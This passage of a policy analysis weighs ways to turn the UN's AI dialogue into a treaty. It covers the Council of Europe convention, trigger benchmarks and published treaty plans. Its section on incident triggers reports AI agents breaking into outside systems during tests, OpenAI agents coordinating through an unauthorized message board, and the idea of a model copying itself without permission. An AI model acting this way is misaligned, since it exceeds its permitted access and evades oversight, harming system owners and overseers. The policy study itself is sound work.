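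The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, was more cautious than Guterres. According to Xinhua, it urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed that poorer countries share regional pools of AI chips. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants wanted an international initiative to keep the most advanced models under human control.

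Two leaders suggested ways to act without waiting for a treaty. Mottley wanted buyers to be able to cut off an AI system in an emergency, and said this "has to be a condition of the sale". French President Emmanuel Macron, in a video message, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before entering a market. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call.

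Making market access conditional on signing a voluntary text would give the text force, because a company that refused to sign would lose sales. Governments control access to their own markets and can set such conditions without American consent, but they have to consider American retaliation. That was enough to make Canada drop its digital services tax, and Barbados has far less to bargain with. A condition set by the European Union would be much harder for a company or the US government to dismiss.

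### The Council of Europe: from a study to a treaty

The Council of Europe has already moved from studying AI to adopting a treaty on it. The Council is a human rights organization in Strasbourg with 46 member states, and is separate from the European Union. In September 2019, its Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, set up a temporary committee to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain.

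The committee completed its feasibility study in December 2020. It reviewed existing treaties, found that none dealt specifically with AI, and compared ways to fill the gaps, from voluntary guidelines to a new convention. It favored a combination of binding and non-binding instruments. A year later, it delivered a list of possible elements for the binding part.

The temporary committee's term ended in 2021, so governments could not leave the subject with it indefinitely. The ministers set up a new committee to negotiate, and in mid-2022 they confirmed that it should draft a binding convention. Negotiators had hoped to finish in 2023 but did not agree on the text until March 2024. The Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May.

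The first committee in this sequence had to answer a legal question, and its answer went to a body that could open negotiations. The UN's Dialogue produces a summary of the discussion, and no body has to respond to it. This difference may matter more than the dates. However, the ministers probably gave the committee that question because many of them were already open to a treaty. The European Union was writing its own AI law in the same years, so most of the member states expected to have binding rules at home with or without a treaty.

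The membership also helped, because the negotiating governments already shared most of the principles that the treaty would state. The negotiators came from the Council of Europe's 46 member states, the European Union and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. China did not take part, and Russia had left the Council in 2022 after invading Ukraine.

The US government and several others wanted the convention to cover only public authorities, while the European Commission wanted it to cover private companies as well. Under the compromise, each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party must address the risks, but it can choose whether to apply the convention's own duties or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare its choice.

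Negotiators made other concessions. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, and the convention does not cover national defense. Research and development is mostly exempt until a system is tested or used in ways that could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention bans no particular use of AI, so it lacks the common limits that the red lines campaign wanted. Each party must assess for itself whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

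These concessions got the United States to sign, but they also made the treaty much less demanding. Its main duties concern transparency, accountability, privacy, equal treatment and remedies for people whose rights an AI system has affected. A country with a modern data protection law and working courts already meets many of them. The treaty contains little about the dangers that the Security Council discussed in September 2026, and a government could join it without placing any new duty on the company that trains the most powerful model in its territory.

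As with the Paris Agreement in 2015, flexible duties helped bring in the US government, but its support depended on who was president. The Biden administration signed the AI convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature in Vilnius, along with Britain, the European Union and seven other states. The Trump administration has shown no interest in ratifying it.

The convention requires only five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, which is few by the standards of UN treaties. But it had no target date for reaching that number, and governments have moved slowly. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, and Switzerland the following month. A year after the ceremony in Vilnius, the convention was still not in force. The Swiss government, one of whose officials had chaired the negotiations, decided in February 2025 to ratify and gave its ministries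 until the end of 2026 to prepare a first draft of the changes to Swiss law.

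## Options for an AI dialogue that could lead to a treaty

The Council of Europe's ministers gave their first AI committee a question and a limited time to answer it. The UN General Assembly could do the same when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, between September 2027 and September 2028. Under the Dialogue's present terms, governments can complete that review without discussing a treaty, so its supporters would have to propose a conversion clause.

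### Five kinds of clause

The wordings in the table are invented.

| Design | Sample wording | Who decides | If governments do not agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review that must end in a vote | "The Assembly shall vote by 15 December 2028 on whether to open negotiations on a binding AI agreement." | General Assembly | The Dialogue continues |
| Dated negotiating mandate | "A conference shall open in March 2029 and adopt a treaty text by June 2030." | The Assembly opens the talks; the conference adopts the text | Governments extend the talks or drop them |
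| Sunset clause | "The Dialogue shall end on 31 December 2029 unless the Assembly renews it or has opened treaty talks." | General Assembly | The Dialogue ends |
| Benchmark trigger | "Treaty talks shall open within six months if the Scientific Panel reports that an AI system has copied itself to outside computers without permission." | The Panel judges the facts; the Assembly sets the consequence in advance | No talks until the Panel reports this |
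| Opt-in group | "Any thirty states may negotiate a treaty among themselves, which others may join later." | The states in the group | The Dialogue continues without a treaty |

A required vote would stop governments from ending the review with a promise to keep talking, but the Assembly could cancel the vote with a later resolution. Under its rules, a majority could also adjourn the debate without taking a position on its substance. The most likely failure is therefore postponement. A clear defeat would be worse for supporters, because opponents could cite it for years.

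A dated mandate settles whether to negotiate, so governments would argue instead about what the talks should cover. Those that do not want to negotiate would press for a vague or very narrow subject. The conference might then finish on time with a text that adds little, or keep extending its sessions, as the plastics negotiators have done.

The sunset clause is probably the weakest of the five options. It would put pressure on the governments that value the Dialogue, while the US government, which rejects global governance of AI, would lose little if the Dialogue ended. Supporters would probably renew the Dialogue each time, making the expiry date a formality.

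A benchmark trigger can fail because governments dispute whether the benchmark has been met, or because it no longer measures what worried them when they chose it.

A group of willing countries can adopt a treaty without the consent of opponents, as the landmine ban showed, but the group may not include the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are based. Trade restrictions could make staying out more expensive. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe a proposal by Trager and colleagues for an international organization that would certify countries' compliance with AI standards. To be certified, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. These restrictions would have little effect unless a market as large as the European Union took part.

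### What a benchmark could measure

Finke proposes four criteria for judging a condition in an AI agreement. In descending order of the weight Finke gives them, they are accuracy (the condition tracks the real danger), sovereignty (it leaves governments enough control over their own affairs), verifiability (everyone can tell whether it has been met) and precedent (it resembles something that has worked before).

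Finke designed these criteria for the opposite problem, in which states must decide when to relax an existing limit on the computing power used to train AI. Relaxing it by mistake could be catastrophic, whereas opening treaty talks by mistake would only waste some time in meetings. A trigger that only opens talks can therefore be somewhat inaccurate. Verifiability matters more, because opponents could delay the talks for years by disputing whether the test had been met. Sovereignty matters less, since no state has to sign the result. If the trigger imposed limits immediately, Finke's ranking would make more sense.

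Companies' incentives also depend on what meeting a condition would lead to. Finke expects them to work hard to meet a condition for relaxing limits, whether or not AI has become safer. If meeting the condition would lead to new rules, they would have a reason to stop just short of meeting it or keep their results private.

**Model capability.** Tests of what AI can do look precise but become outdated quickly. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent then scored 2.5 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the developer Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. If governments had set a trigger at 25 percent when the index appeared, a model would have crossed it within 13 months, before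 the second UN Dialogue met.

The exact wording would also have mattered. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores about 21 percent in Anthropic's table, so a clause that required models from two companies to pass 25 percent might not have been triggered yet. The best score doubled about every three months on average, and it can double only once more before it passes 80 percent. Negotiators who wanted a capability trigger in 2028 would probably need a harder test.

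A trigger that has to work only once can still serve its purpose if it is crossed early. The larger problem is deciding what the score means. An AI system that does good freelance work is economically useful, but the index does not measure whether it could escape its developer's control. Tests of dangerous abilities are also hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well but be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomized trial of whether AI helps non-experts with this kind of task.

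Computing power is easier to measure, and many proposals regulate any model whose training uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The thresholds that Scholefield and colleagues found in proposals for international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. These thresholds also become outdated. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ operations five years from now would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations today.

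**Serious incidents.** Whether the AI intrusions disclosed in 2026 would have met an incident trigger depends on how the trigger is defined. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September.

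| An incident counts if an AI system... | Would the 2026 intrusions have counted? |
|---|---|
| enters an outside computer system without its owner's permission | Yes, several times |
| acts outside its developer's control | Probably, but governments could argue about it |
| kills or injures someone | No, judging by the companies' disclosures |

The middle definition best matches many governments' concerns but is the hardest to apply. Anthropic judged that its models had behaved recklessly but found no attempt at concealment, so a government defending the company could call the cases testing accidents. OpenAI's agents, which coordinated through an unauthorized message board, fit the definition more clearly. Lawmakers have sometimes chosen a narrower definition. California's AI safety law, SB 53, counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

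Counting incidents would avoid some of these arguments, but the number also rises when more people use AI or report problems. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Finke also notes that an opponent of relaxing limits could cause incidents deliberately, and a supporter of a treaty could do the same to start talks. Companies might respond to an incident trigger by disclosing less. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting for evidence of danger at all. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, they say, so governments need to act before someone trains it.

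**A finding by the Scientific Panel.** The reports of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cannot recommend a treaty, but the General Assembly could ask the Panel a factual question and decide for itself what should follow from the answer, as in the sample wording above. The Panel would be able to answer because it describes its task as documenting scientific consensus and disagreement. The clause should specify whether the answer must appear in the Panel's yearly report, in a shorter brief or in the updates that, according to CADE, the Panel gives governments up to twice a year.

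The question would also need to specify what happens if the scientists disagree. In the dispute over dumping radioactive waste, that rule decided which side benefited from uncertainty. And if one sentence in a report could open treaty talks, governments would have a strong reason to lobby the Panel's 40 members and fight over who is appointed. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests using the Panel's work to guide the co-chairs' consultations, which would be less risky.

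**Compliance with voluntary pledges.** Outsiders can easily check whether companies keep simple promises, such as publishing a safety policy or letting independent testers examine a model before release. It is harder to tell whether keeping those promises makes AI safer. Unlike the other benchmarks, this one gives companies that want to avoid a treaty a reason to behave better. But it also gives them a reason to promise little, and the carmakers' 140-gram pledge shows that a company may do less than its share when the industry is judged as a whole.

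Of the four, a factual finding by the Panel seems the best basis for a trigger to open talks, provided the Panel is asked a narrow question. It could use capability scores and incident reports as evidence, so governments would not have to choose one test years in advance.

### Four published plans

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States have drafted a full treaty. It aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until someone can develop it safely. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Owners of more than 16 advanced AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The treaty would also restrict some research, because better methods could otherwise offset the limits on computing power.

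A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could amend it by consensus. The agreement would have no expiry date, but a conference would review it every three years. A state could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Other states could still act against it, with military force as a last resort, if it tried to build superintelligence.

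Scher and colleagues also describe six stages from today's talks to the safe development of superintelligence. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and research on verification. They would then set up secure channels and notify each other of major training runs, before negotiating limits and putting the treaty into effect. The incident channel the two governments discussed in November 2026 would fit the second stage. However, the plan has no dates or tests for moving between stages. It relies on political will increasing, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the will for the full agreement does not yet exist.

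Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would itself contain the condition for a pause. National AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold, revise it as technology improved, and examine models above it during development. If they found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to pause work on that model. Allowing revisions avoids fixing the threshold for years, but the proposal leaves "unacceptable" undefined, and an institute may be reluctant to stop its own country's leading company.

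Scholefield and colleagues recognize that governments may not agree to such a treaty until people have seen concrete harm, so they recommend setting up incident reporting first. Their review also includes an idea from Villalobos and Maas that is closer to a conversion clause. Governments would adopt a framework convention on AI that lists its future protocols and gives a timetable for negotiating each one.

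Finke recommends starting with binding limits that would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or end the agreement. But an extension would also require agreement, so a state that wanted to free its companies from the limits could refuse both the conditions and the extension. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen subset of members could be enough, which would reduce this problem if the subset left out the reluctant state. A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a major AI data center has taken so far.

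The fourth plan is the only one written for the UN Dialogue. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026), who work on multilateral policy at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, propose a 24-month process. Governments would spend six months agreeing on the outline, a year developing the contents and six months negotiating a text to submit to the General Assembly. The resulting "roadmap" would have six annexes on subjects such as testing the most advanced models, access to computing power and making national rules compatible.

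This would give the Dialogue the draft and timetable it now lacks. But Camelli and de Mooij's minimum version would present the annexes as "frameworks rather than binding obligations", and they do not say what should happen if governments miss a date. The first Dialogue ended with a summary by the co-chairs, not the agreed outline they had hoped for. De Mooij observes in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that including every country gives the process legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on substance.

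### A clause for the 2027 review

The following clause requires a vote, allows it to be brought forward, and provides a fallback for states that want to proceed without the rest. It assumes that the Assembly adopts it in December 2027.

1. The co-chairs of an expert group shall submit a draft agreement on reporting and investigating serious AI incidents by 30 June 2028, whether or not the group has reached consensus.
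2. The General Assembly shall vote by 15 December 2028 on opening negotiations based on that draft.
3. If thirty member states declare that a serious AI incident has occurred, the Assembly shall hold the vote within sixty days.
4. Negotiations shall open within three months of a vote in favor and finish within fifteen months. The conference may adopt the text by a two-thirds vote, and only the Assembly may extend the talks.
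5. If the Assembly rejects negotiations or does not vote in time, any thirty states may negotiate on the basis of the draft. The Dialogue shall continue in either case.

The subject is limited to reporting because governments agreed quickly on reporting nuclear accidents after Chernobyl, when they already had guidelines to work from. They can also agree on reporting without settling how capable a model must be to count as dangerous. Paragraph 3 deliberately leaves "serious" undefined because thirty declarations are easy to count and a false alarm would only bring the vote forward.

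Adopting this clause would be the first difficulty. The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote. If supporters insisted on doing the same again, opponents could probably remove most of these provisions, so supporters would have to accept a recorded vote.

Suppose most governments, including those of the United States and China, come to favor an agreement, open talks in March 2029 and finish by June 2030. They would probably have reached a treaty without the clause, but it would save time by providing a draft. There might still be disputes over funding, because poorer countries could ask for help investigating incidents before they accepted reporting duties.

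If the US government objects and most others do not, the clause can still lead to a treaty. The co-chairs can submit a draft without American consent, the Assembly can vote to open talks, and the conference can adopt a text by vote. But the treaty would not bind the United States. Members could require American companies operating in their markets to report incidents there, such as the OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government database, though the US government might threaten tariffs in response. Members would have much less power to learn about an incident inside a company's American data center.

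The objector could also offer a voluntary reporting scheme before the vote. Some governments would prefer that to a treaty without the United States, so the vote might fail. Under paragraph 5, the remaining supporters could carry on, but with fewer members and less money. The clause would therefore give them a way around a veto but would do little to change the objector's mind.

Suppose that AI agents disable hospital networks in several countries in August 2028. Thirty governments declare a serious incident within a week, and the Assembly votes by October instead of December. Having the June draft helps more than saving about two months, because governments can start negotiating while public attention is high. If the attack came in February, they would have to vote before the draft was due, and the clause would help much less.

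After the incident, people might also see the draft as inadequate and demand limits on the most capable models. Those limits would take far longer to negotiate than a reporting duty. Governments could finish the reporting agreement first and discuss limits separately, as they did with accident reporting and reactor safety after Chernobyl. If they put both into one treaty, the dispute over limits could delay the reporting rules.

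### Whether a deadline would do harm

A treaty deadline might drive important states out of the voluntary talks. A conversion clause would confirm the US government's suspicions, but the immediate loss might be small, since the United States already opposes much of the UN's work on AI. Undecided governments matter more. They might attend a discussion with no consequences but avoid one that leads to a treaty, or send delegates told to say very little.

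Keeping the Dialogue separate from the negotiations, as the sample clause does, would let a government stay in one without joining the other. The US-China talks need more caution because either government can end them at will. An incident channel is useful even if it never leads to a treaty, and attaching a treaty deadline to it would risk losing the channel for a small chance of a treaty.

Other critics doubt that a treaty is feasible soon. Scholefield and colleagues describe researchers who point to US-Chinese competition, different national approaches and slow ratification, and who would strengthen existing institutions and voluntary standards first. This is a good argument against a 2030 deadline for a comprehensive treaty, but a weaker one against a reporting agreement that needs few ratifications, because governments could keep improving their voluntary standards while they negotiated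 it.

A deadline could also commit states to rules before anyone knows which ones work. Experts are far from agreement, with proposed computing thresholds spanning a ten-thousandfold range. Negotiators can reduce this risk by putting general duties in the treaty and technical numbers in an annex that members can change by vote. Scher and colleagues would let a technical body revise many definitions, subject to the council's veto. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for common standards for the most advanced systems and common methods of checking them, according to a United Nations transcript of the July Dialogue. A later protocol could include both once the methods exist.

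Scher and colleagues argue that the longer governments wait, the harder it will be to locate and monitor AI chips, because the chips are spreading. If someone trains a dangerous model in the meantime, rules would also have to control how people use it, which requires more intrusive inspections than a limit on training.

Announcing limits years in advance could speed up the activity that governments want to restrict. If companies knew that a cap on training would begin in 2030, they would have a reason to buy chips and train their largest models in 2029. An incident-reporting treaty would not create this incentive. To prevent a rush before a training cap, governments would need temporary limits during the negotiations, or rules that also covered models trained before the treaty took effect.
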